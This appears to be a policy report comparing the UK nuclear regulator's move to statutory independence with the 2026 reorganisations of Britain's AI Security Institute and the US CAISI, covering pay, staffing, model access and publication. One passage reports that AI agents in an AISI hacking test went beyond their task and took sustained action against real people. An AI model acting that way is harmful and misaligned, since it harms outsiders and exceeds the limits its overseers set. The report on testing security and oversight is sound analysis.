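| Funding | Mostly industry fees | About 95% industry fees | Still mostly industry fees, with its own budget and accounts |
| Governance | HSE's board | Its own board, without a basis in law | Its own board, set up by law |
| Legal powers | Ministers and HSE hold them | No change | ONR holds them itself |

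Industry fees alone did not protect the agency's hiring. Nuclear companies were paying about 95 per cent of its costs, but it still needed approval from several parts of government to recruit specialists, at a time when the civil service was not growing. The Energy Act 2013 removed that obstacle by taking ONR's staff out of the civil service, while keeping them eligible for civil service pensions. According to ONR's agreement with its sponsor department, the Cabinet Office's standard controls don't apply to it, though some of the government's financial controls do (ONR, 2018).

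ONR's freedom has limits. Ministers appoint its chair and approve its annual plan, and its arrangements for setting pay needed the Treasury's agreement.

DECC also expected independence to cost ONR about £4 million a year in value added tax that it could have reclaimed as part of HSE, which the industry would have to cover through higher fees. ONR also had to build its own support services. BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), the review that the Act required, found that functions such as finance and personnel had been "either shared or poorly resourced" after the split. The review also found that, because ONR no longer counted as part of the Crown for export purposes, it needed a separate licence each time it wanted to share controlled nuclear information with an organisation abroad. A licence usually took about six months.

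### Did pay or legal form bring in the inspectors?

The first improvement came from changes inside HSE, which raised pay and opened offices in London and Cheltenham for recruits who did not want to work at its headquarters in Bootle, near Liverpool. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) 2nd Mission to the United Kingdom* (2009), 31 inspectors joined in 2008/09 and eight retired or resigned. The eight departures were roughly 5 per cent of a staff of about 166, half the attrition rate at the American agricultural agencies before their move. Since few inspectors were leaving, the inspectorate's main problem was finding recruits and preparing for retirements.

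A net gain of 23 inspectors a year would have closed the gap between 166 and 228 in under three years, without any new law. The regulator credited the improvement to higher salaries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulator responds to Sizewell A leak criticism*. The new offices and a better-organised recruitment programme probably helped too, but they came at about the same time as the pay rises, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The financial crisis may also have made a secure public job more attractive.

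HSE had used pay to solve a similar problem before. In March 1981 ten of the inspectorate's 102 posts were empty, according to Hansard (1981), the record of parliamentary proceedings. Later in the decade inspectors received two substantial pay rises (Hansard's *Nuclear Installations Inspectorate*), and HSE recruited 19 inspectors between April 1987 and February 1988 (Hansard (1988)). But the advantage didn't last, and in a later dispute inspectors who still earned less than their counterparts in industry refused to work overtime for 18 months, according to The Independent's *Recruitment crisis leads to nuclear safety fears*.

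This history is the best argument for changing the legal form, because inside HSE each large pay rise needed special approval, and industry pay could pull ahead again before the next one. A regulator that sets its own terms can respond sooner. In 2011, when ONR still had many vacancies despite the pay rises, DECC argued that only legislation could remove the remaining obstacles. DECC was promoting the legislation, but the vacancies do suggest that higher pay had not been enough.

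Hiring increased when ONR became a corporation. IMechE's *ONR seeks nuclear engineers* reported that it planned to take on up to 150 extra engineers over two years, equal to more than a third of its 2011 workforce. In its annual report for 2014/15, its first year as a corporation, ONR said that it had recruited more staff than ever before. The timing fits DECC's argument about hiring controls, but some of those recruits may have filled posts that ONR could not fill earlier, which would have raised hiring only temporarily. The plan for the new body also included extra funding, with an average of £8.2 million a year for additional salaries. A record intake doesn't show how much ONR grew, because it doesn't account for staff who left. In the following year's report, ONR said that senior departures and the retirement of many long-serving staff had put some strain on its teams.

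The expected surge in work also came late. BEIS noted in 2022 that new nuclear development may have been slower than expected since ONR's creation, which would have eased the shortage whatever the regulator's legal form. The delay also undermines DECC's estimate that the reform would bring a net benefit of £25.7 million over ten years. That estimate included £60.9 million from opening the first new reactor a month sooner, in 2018, but Hinkley Point C, the first of the new stations, was still under construction in 2025. Without the £60.9 million, the estimated costs exceed the benefits by about £35 million, though the costs would also have been lower because ONR would have needed fewer inspectors.

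ONR still had to compete for specialists after it became a corporation. RUSI's *Nuclear power industry aims to address staff shortage* (2018) included a warning that projects could take longer to approve if ONR failed to build capacity. In 2023/24 ONR was taking part in a national taskforce on skills shortages that affected regulation as well as the rest of the industry. It was also still aligning pay between its safety, security and other regulatory staff a decade after leaving HSE. On this evidence, higher pay started the recovery, and the new legal form probably made it easier to sustain.

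### Independence, and the criticism of 2025

The reform was also meant to protect inspectors' decisions from political and commercial pressure. Before 2014, ministers held many of the legal powers and delegated them to HSE, which delegated them to ONR. The Act gave the powers directly to ONR and created a statutory post of chief nuclear inspector. Nuclear companies cannot withhold their fees over a decision they dislike, so the fees are less of a threat to ONR's independence than they may appear.

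The choice of sponsoring department gave ONR further protection. For ONR's first 12 years as a corporation, the Department for Work and Pensions, which had no stake in building power stations, answered to Parliament for it. The 2022 review found that this arrangement worked well and that none of those involved wanted to change it. The review had an independent leader, but its team were civil servants from the two departments that dealt most with ONR, so they were partly assessing their own arrangements. However, the IAEA had also assessed ONR's independence favourably in 2019.

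The government nevertheless announced on 2 July 2026 that sponsorship of ONR would move to the energy department on 1 August, according to ONR (2026). ONR now answers to Parliament through the department responsible for the government's nuclear power policy, which removes one of the safeguards that the review had praised. ONR's statutory status did not prevent the reorganisation, but it spared staff most of the disruption, because inspectors kept the same employer and ONR has its own pay terms, IT and personnel systems.

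By then ONR faced a different kind of criticism. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that "the current regulatory and delivery model is failing" and that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Its 47 recommendations included a nuclear commission to act as a single decision maker (Pinsent Masons' *'Radical reset' needed to simplify UK nuclear regulation, claims industry review*). The government accepted them all, according to the think tank Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025).

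The taskforce described Britain's nuclear regulators, including ONR, as expert and independent, and praised the industry's safety record. It criticised complexity, duplication and excessive caution across the whole sector, including the companies. A regulator can have skilled, independent staff and still make projects slower and more expensive than they need to be. Fee funding may even encourage this, because a regulator that can charge for extra scrutiny has less financial reason to limit it.

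### What an AI testing team could copy

The measures HSE took first are the easiest to copy. A government does not need to change the law to approve higher pay for a named group of specialists or to open an office where they want to live. Turning Stone's proposals into a corporation took more than five years, and an AI testing team losing researchers to industry could not wait that long. But the pay rises might have to be much larger than the inspectors' 15 per cent, given what AI companies can offer.

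Statutory status, which some people have proposed for AI testing bodies, could give a testing team its own board, powers in its own name and a sponsor that isn't trying to attract investment from the companies the team tests. It would help with recruitment only if the law also freed the team from civil service controls on pay and hiring, as the Energy Act did for ONR. A body outside the Crown might also face ONR's problem with export licences if it wanted to share sensitive results with foreign partners.

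Fee funding is much harder to copy. In 2011 Great Britain had 38 licensed nuclear sites, run by 17 companies that could not operate without the regulator's permission. One estimated that each day's delay in restarting a reactor could cost it between £0.5 million and £1.25 million. The companies had to pay for inspectors, but they also benefited from having enough of them.

AI companies mostly give British and American testers access by choice, and don't need the testers' approval to release a model. If a testing team charged for voluntary tests, it would depend for its income on the companies it assessed, and they could stop taking part. Lawmakers could impose a compulsory levy without creating a licensing system. But AI companies would have less reason than nuclear operators to support the levy, because they would have no approval process for extra testers to speed up.

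## The UK AI Security Institute's move to the Cabinet Office, 2026

In July 2026 the government announced that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would move to the Cabinet Office. AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and, unlike the nuclear regulator, had no legal status of its own. Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, could therefore move it on his own authority when he abolished DSIT.

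In early December the institute was still testing models, publishing and advising the prime minister. It is harder to tell whether it had lost any capacity, because a testing accident, an interruption in its access to American models and new money for AI testing all came within the same four and a half months.

### Three changes of name and one of parent

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, two months after DSIT opened. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, dates its launch to the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so some accounts leave out its first seven months.

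All three renamings happened inside DSIT. The second turned a temporary taskforce into a standing institute, and the third put more emphasis on crime and national security, but staff kept the same employer each time. The institute also kept expanding, and in a 2024 progress report AISI announced plans for an office in San Francisco. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office and kept its name. It had not changed departments before, so its history offers no earlier transfer to compare with this one.

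On 30 November 2026, the page of the institute's website that carried *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of DSIT. Perhaps nobody had edited the footer, or perhaps the institute's budget and payroll had not yet moved to the Cabinet Office.

### Staff and pay

The institute had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 and paid them well above the normal civil service scale. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert online in August 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", as the table shows.

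| Level | Base salary (£) | Technical allowance (£) | Total (£) | Allowance as share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39,850 | 25,150–35,150 | 65,000–75,000 | 39–47 |
| 4 | 47,355 | 37,645–47,645 | 85,000–95,000 | 44–50 |
| 5 | 61,620 | 43,380–53,380 | 105,000–115,000 | 41–46 |
| 6 | 74,605 | 50,395–60,395 | 125,000–135,000 | 40–45 |
| 7 | 74,605 | 70,395 | 145,000 | 49 |

The advert places the job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data staff, on the grounds that the role needs deep expertise in frontier AI. The most senior researchers would lose almost half their pay if a new parent department stopped the allowance. The advert still offered the allowance after the move, which is mildly reassuring, but the text is undated and may predate the reorganisation.

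The need for approval limits the institute's pay more than its budget does. Employing a hundred people at £105,000, the middle of the range, would cost £10.5 million a year, or a little over £12 million with employer's pension contributions. That is less than a fifth of the institute's £66 million budget. Doubling all their allowances would add about £4 million. The Cabinet Office could probably find that money if researchers began to leave, but it would still need approval to pay it, as the Health and Safety Executive did for its nuclear inspectors.

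The institute also has some freedom over whom it hires. According to its careers page, it can offer technical jobs to people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, while other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Technical candidates take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise at home, and have two to four interviews. Not every role requires national security vetting. Where it is required, candidates usually need at least two years' recent residence in Britain for the lower levels and at least ten for Developed Vetting.

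If the Cabinet Office required Developed Vetting, as the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office did for former aid staff, the residence rules would shut out most researchers who had recently come from abroad. In November 2026 the careers page still listed the old, flexible rules. But it also still listed DSIT as the parent department, so it is weak evidence that the Cabinet Office had decided to keep them.

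### The missing attrition rate

A headcount and a pay scale don't show how long people stay. The careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, a former research director, but does not give the dates they left those posts. Both may have left before July, in which case their departures are unrelated to the move.

Even with exact dates, a few months would be too short to show much. Suppose that 10 per cent of the technical staff normally leave each year, as at the American agricultural research agencies before their relocation. A team of 100 would then expect to lose about four people between 21 July and 5 December. If people left independently of one another, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of losing eight or more, so eight departures would be a warning sign. But AI researchers are in great demand and may well change jobs more often than agricultural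 economists. If 20 per cent normally left each year, eight departures would be about normal. Interpreting the number of departures after the move therefore requires knowing the institute's usual rate before it.

### Access to models before the move

The institute's staff could study advanced models before release, but only if companies agreed, because the institute had no legal power to make them share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" and write that its tests before release found dozens of vulnerabilities. They also credit it with attracting excellent technical staff for less than private-sector pay.

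In one report, AISI used that access to compare models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, and to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. In another study, which it featured on its home page in October 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

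### The case for a stronger centre

Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the break-up of DSIT on 21 July, while it was still in progress. The Cabinet Office published a fact sheet the next day. Science and innovation went to the business department, and telecoms and online safety to the culture department. AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the institute went to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet directly. The new office contains a new AI Taskforce responsible for the government's overall AI strategy.

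The government argued that technology underlies every sector of the economy rather than being a separate one, so its functions belong in the departments where they can do most good. AI affects every department, and the prime minister's office is better placed than a small science ministry to make the others act. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced on 24 July that Patrick Vallance would chair the AI taskforce. Saran's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026) reports that Vallance had just stepped down as science minister and that the AI taskforce borrowed from Britain's Covid-19 taskforce. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott as the official who would run it.

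The argument has some force for a testing team. Its findings matter only if someone acts on them, and the departments that would have to act, such as those responsible for defence, health and policing, don't answer to a science minister. The vaccine experts valued their direct line to the prime minister, though they seldom used it. But the institute already had such a line through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advised the prime minister. Making that connection official was probably the move's main benefit to the institute.

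### The case against the break-up

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop put the Institute for Government's case against closing DSIT. She called its creation a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic, because it put related subjects under one minister. DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments, but by 2026 it had got through the upheaval of being set up. Closing it meant starting again, with new IT, new pay negotiations and lost working time. She wrote that restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. She argued that if Burnham thought DSIT was too weak, he should have given it more backing.

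She also objected to how the government had divided the work. DSIT could consider AI alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they run on and the government's own digital plans. Three departments, each with wider responsibilities than DSIT had, now share those subjects, and the AI minister works across two of them. Dunlop doubted that a place at the centre of government would be enough to get the public sector using AI.

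Dunlop wrote just after the change, so her article predicts its effects and is not evidence that it did harm. Some of her argument applies less to the institute than to the rest of DSIT. She observed that most functions were returning to where they had been before 2023, but the institute had never belonged to another department. The largest costs she describes come from merging thousands of staff, whereas the institute moved as a single team. Her point about coordination does apply, because the institute had priority access to a national computing programme while DSIT was responsible for both. The fact sheet does not mention that programme, so it leaves open whether the institute must now negotiate with another department for computing time.

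The Cabinet Office was also reorganising when the institute arrived. It was giving up its work on equality, public sector fraud, digital identity and the screening of foreign investment, partly to make the centre of government smaller. A new agency was to take over security vetting, recruitment services and shared services such as payroll. A testing team that needs clearances and specialist hires could therefore be moving at the same time as the offices that handle them. The radiation laboratory in New York had a similar problem when it joined a Department of Homeland Security that was still being set up, though the comparison is limited because the Cabinet Office is an old department with working systems.

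### The Government Digital Service gets a third home

The same reorganisation moved another specialist unit, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and improves online public services. GDS started in the Cabinet Office and had already moved once, to DSIT. On 21 July 2026 Civil Service World reported that it was unclear which department would take GDS next. The fact sheet, published the next day, placed it in the renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

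GDS's history is evidence against the idea that the Cabinet Office suits technical teams. Dunlop wrote that GDS had struggled to change other departments' digital services while it was in the Cabinet Office. Its transfer to DSIT then made senior recruitment difficult and led to a good deal of internal reorganisation. GDS moved again soon after resolving these problems.

The new arrangement also splits closely related work. The Cabinet Office now leads on getting civil servants to use AI, but the government's Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector, moved to the culture department as part of GDS. The two departments could still cooperate well, but their ministers will have different priorities and budgets.

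The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office under a government that wanted a strong centre of government. The Government Digital Service had left the Cabinet Office under a different government, which wanted a strong technology department. A later prime minister with less interest in AI could move the institute out just as quickly.

### Who has led the institute since July

The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back at the end of September as the institute's full-time chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser "due to personal circumstances". She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course.

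The announcement that Leung was stepping back came nine weeks after the reorganisation, but the official reason is unrelated to the move, so hers shouldn't count as an excess departure. The change still affects the institute's capacity because she helped build its research programme. As vice-chair she can pass on much of what she knows, which she couldn't have done if she had resigned, but she has less time to do it.

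By November, Henry de Zoete was the institute's director and Nate Burnikell its director of research, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. The institute's careers page listed no technical vacancies that month, though it did advertise for an engineer to look after workplace IT. A hiring freeze after the move could explain the lack of technical vacancies, but the institute may also have filled its posts or been between recruitment rounds.

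### What else happened in those months

The institute's testing was disrupted that autumn for reasons that had little to do with its parent department. In August it reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task in a test of hacking ability and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and put several teams to work on security, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The teams tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests. Most testing resumed in the week of 1 October.

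Meanwhile the institute lost early access to American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a September report that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days.

The table sets out the events that could affect the institute's output after July, apart from the move itself.

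| Time in 2026 | Event | Likely effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| August to late September | Pause in the riskiest cyber tests | Fewer tests, more work on security |
| Late September to mid-October | American companies withhold new models for 17 days | Delayed tests |
| End of September | Leung leaves her full-time posts | Uncertain |
| By the end of November | New Budget money, partly for testing frontier AI | More capacity, but not immediately |

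The Budget money could hide a loss of evaluation capacity, just as the accident could exaggerate one. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) put the money at £500 million, on top of an earlier £200 million, but this also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It does not give the institute's share. Being near the prime minister may have helped the institute's case for funds, but ministers had other reasons to spend more. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

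### Counting publications before and after

Publications are the easiest output to count. A fair count would compare the 132 days from 21 July to 30 November with the previous 132 days, which began on 11 March, and would separate research from announcements.

AISI listed at least three posts in June 2026, the last full month before the move. One introduced a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, another released some of the institute's engineering tools, and the third was a joint statement with Germany. A post on a partnership with Australia's AI safety institute had come out on 25 May. Between 21 July and 30 November, the institute published at least four items, or about one a month: the August incident report, the October account of its new security measures, the letter to the prime minister, and technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. *AISI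 outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported on the guidance on 12 October.

These figures show only that the institute went on publishing, not that its output fell from three a month to one. Both are minimums, and the second is much more likely to be incomplete because it doesn't come from a continuous list. The items also differ greatly in size. A joint statement with Germany may take officials a few weeks to agree, while a new benchmark can occupy researchers for most of a year, but each counts as one post.

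Even a complete count of publications would show little about the move's effects this soon, because it would include work begun earlier. The hacking research behind the November letter is an example. Woollacott reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months. The February estimate was five months old when DSIT closed. If losing DSIT disrupted new projects, the resulting gap in publications might not appear until well into 2027.

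The publication count could also rise because testing has failed. Two of the four items published after the move concern the accident, which reduced the amount of testing, and the repairs that followed. Much of the institute's work is never made public, and AISI states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive.

A better measure would be the number of models tested before release, together with the time from receiving each model to reporting back to its developer. Speed matters because models are improving so quickly that a team working at its old pace would fall behind. With a doubling time of five months, the tasks that models can complete become about a third longer during a two-month pause.

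### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. According to Self, they warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee and control it. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, and they warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun.

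Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it did so the next day, as he spoke to a committee of senior MPs. He told them the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also gave the institute two more tasks, publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and sharing its expertise with other countries.

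The best available evidence for the government's side of the argument is that, four months after the move, the institute's directors could give the prime minister a technical warning, which he used at once. They may not have needed to be in the Cabinet Office to do so. Leung had advised the previous prime minister while the institute was still in DSIT, and the alarming news about AI would probably have reached Downing Street from any department.

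The letter is even weaker evidence of the institute's independence. It supported the policy that Burnham was about to announce, so he had good reason to publish it. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed him, such as evidence that the government's own use of AI was unsafe. The institute now belongs to the department that promotes AI across the civil service. DSIT also promoted AI, so the conflict of interest is not new, but the minister who could withhold an awkward report is now closer to the prime minister.

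Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard the technical staff as the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. The extra work of setting international standards and helping foreign governments takes up the time of the same experienced people who design the tests, so testing capacity can fall even if nobody resigns.

### Powers in law and status in law

The interruption in access strengthened calls to put the institute's work on a legal footing. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as demands for regulation grew. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity.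 The committee of MPs oversees the business department, not the Cabinet Office, so the ministers it normally questions are no longer responsible for the institute.

A legal power to demand models is different from legal status for the institute. Parliament could give the power to a minister, who would delegate it to the testers, and leave the institute inside the Cabinet Office. Nuclear inspectors worked under a similar arrangement before 2014. Alternatively, Parliament could make the institute a separate body with its own board and pay terms but leave access voluntary. The gap the committee identified concerns the power, and filling it would not by itself protect staff from another reorganisation.

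A power to demand access would end the institute's reliance on goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it can no longer take for granted. Such a power might still not have prevented the interruption in September, because the companies would have had to choose between a duty under British law and a request from the White House. Britain could fine them or keep their products off its market, but an American company might think it riskier to offend its own government. If compelled, a developer that now shares an unfinished model and discusses its weaknesses might also give a regulator only what the law required.

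Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for private firms that check AI systems, particularly those in critical infrastructure, so that Britain's accreditation service could certify the firms. They also want it to lead research on how to verify what AI developers are doing and trace the actions of AI agents. This work would be useful whatever the White House decided. But checks by outside firms could not fully replace tests on unreleased models, which give a government time to prepare before the public, including criminals, can use the models.

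Separate legal status would address the risk of another move more directly. A later prime minister could still change the institute's sponsor, as Burnham did with the nuclear regulator, but its staff would keep their employer and pay. However, the institute would have to run its own support services and would no longer be part of the prime minister's department.

For now the government is relying on companies to cooperate. On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and offered companies the institute's help with evaluating their models. The announcement did not include a power to make companies accept this help.

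## The US AI testing centre: renamed, cut and drawn towards the White House

The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute never formally changed departments. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it was still there in December 2026 under its third name. A formal transfer therefore cannot explain its troubles. It lost three directors in less than eighteen months, and during 2026 White House officials took on part of its management and told it to stop publishing test results.

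The table sorts the events by kind, because each kind could damage a different part of the centre's capacity.

| Date | Event | Kind | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, announces her departure | Loss of a leader | A weaker defence against cuts |
| March 2025 | NIST dismisses 73 probationary staff | Job cuts | Fewer staff, harder recruitment |
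| June 2025 | First new name | Change of mission | Different choice of work |
| About April 2026 | Two White House officials begin to co-manage the centre | Change of reporting line | New priorities, tighter control of results |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the directorship after four days | Loss of a leader | Harder recruitment from AI companies |
| June 2026 | White House officials halt public reports on models | Order not to publish | Fewer public reports, but not fewer tests |
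| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns as director | Loss of a leader | Slower decisions, less influence |
| By October 2026 | Second new name | Change of name | Probably very little |
| October 2026 | Three senior officials are reportedly to move to the White House | Change of reporting line | Less independence, or more influence |

### The job cuts of 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025, but this did not close the institute. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) says that NIST's director had left at the start of the year and Kelly announced her departure in early February, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head when the cuts came.

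On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that this would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted". The people listed were probationary employees, who are much easier to dismiss than other federal staff. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which typically lasts a year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), however, reported that officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss.

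NIST dismissed only 73 people on 3 March, about 15 per cent of the planned number and 2 per cent of its roughly 3,400 employees. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that ran semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act, and that the dismissals included no technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) described the same 42 as people hired under the Act's provisions for recruiting scientists and engineers in critical fields. If Nextgov is right, some of the 42 may have been technical specialists.

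Neither report gives a figure for the institute, but it probably lost few or no researchers to dismissal that month. Accounts of a gutted institute describe the February plan, not what NIST did in March.

The threat of dismissal could still have done some damage. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) argued that people considering a federal job might now think again. Anyone who resigned in February because they expected to be dismissed would not be among the 73. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026, mentions departures from the centre but gives no number, so there is no way to estimate how many more people left than usual.

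Probation can apply to employees who transfer between agencies as well as to new recruits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). An experienced researcher who changed agency alone could therefore become as easy to dismiss as a new recruit. It is less clear whether probation would apply to a whole team that moved along with its function.

### A new name and a changed mission

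In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In slides shown to its advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) said the centre would remain part of NIST and become industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

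The centre's new instructions were less of a break with the past than Lutnick's language suggested. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, help industry write voluntary standards and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security. The old institute had done similar work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that observers had expected a turn from safety to acceleration, but the testing had continued.

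Cooperation with companies even widened. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the other big developers that signed up to help the institute in its early days. By then the centre had carried out about 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the three agreements from its website without explanation, but the centre continued testing.

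In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration added a subject to the new mission. It told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

By October 2026, the centre had been renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. There was no reported change in the centre's tasks. The new name may confuse people searching for old reports, but it seems unlikely to affect testing.

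### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and lost the post after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House had stepped in, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

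Whether Burns left the centre altogether is less certain. The Associated Press wrote in November that the administration had fired the director, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI. In either case, four days as director is too short a time to build up much institutional memory. The greater risk is to recruitment, because the people best qualified to test advanced models mostly work for the companies that make them. A researcher at one of those companies now has reason to wonder whether having worked there could end a government career in its first week.

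Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held other senior government research posts. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, three months after he took over. An official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary. In a letter to Lutnick the following month, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both directors.

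Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took over as acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November, nearly sixteen weeks later.

Technical work continued during the vacancy. In the month Fall resigned, the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the centre later assessed another Chinese model released on 14 August. Experienced staff remained, including Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The lack of a director is more likely to affect senior decisions, such as whom to hire and when to challenge another agency. Johnson observed in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall left just as the White House was giving the centre a larger part in judging which new models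 had dangerous abilities.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. The pause was to last while the administration implemented a new executive order. It followed growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

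The president had signed that executive order a week earlier. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order told agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter that under the order the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to run a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

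Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security received hundreds of technical posts without the people who had filled them. In 2026, by contrast, the White House left the centre's posts and staff in place but assigned part of the centre's subject area to other agencies. A unit can lose influence this way without appearing in any list of reorganisations.

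The security argument for the pause is reasonable. Attackers could use a report on how well a new model finds software flaws, or on which safeguards fail, before anyone has repaired the weakness. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was necessary, but argued that open results help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The two positions are compatible if officials decide case by case what to publish, since the centre can release a model's overall score without explaining how to defeat its safeguards.

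The Journal's sources expected the centre to keep evaluating models internally, and in July two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was doing so. The halt is therefore evidence about who controls the centre's results, but only weak evidence about whether it can still produce them. A long halt could eventually weaken the testing, because outside scientists can't find mistakes in methods they never see, and some researchers may not want a job in which nobody outside government can read their work.

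### What the centre went on publishing

NIST's list of the centre's releases includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

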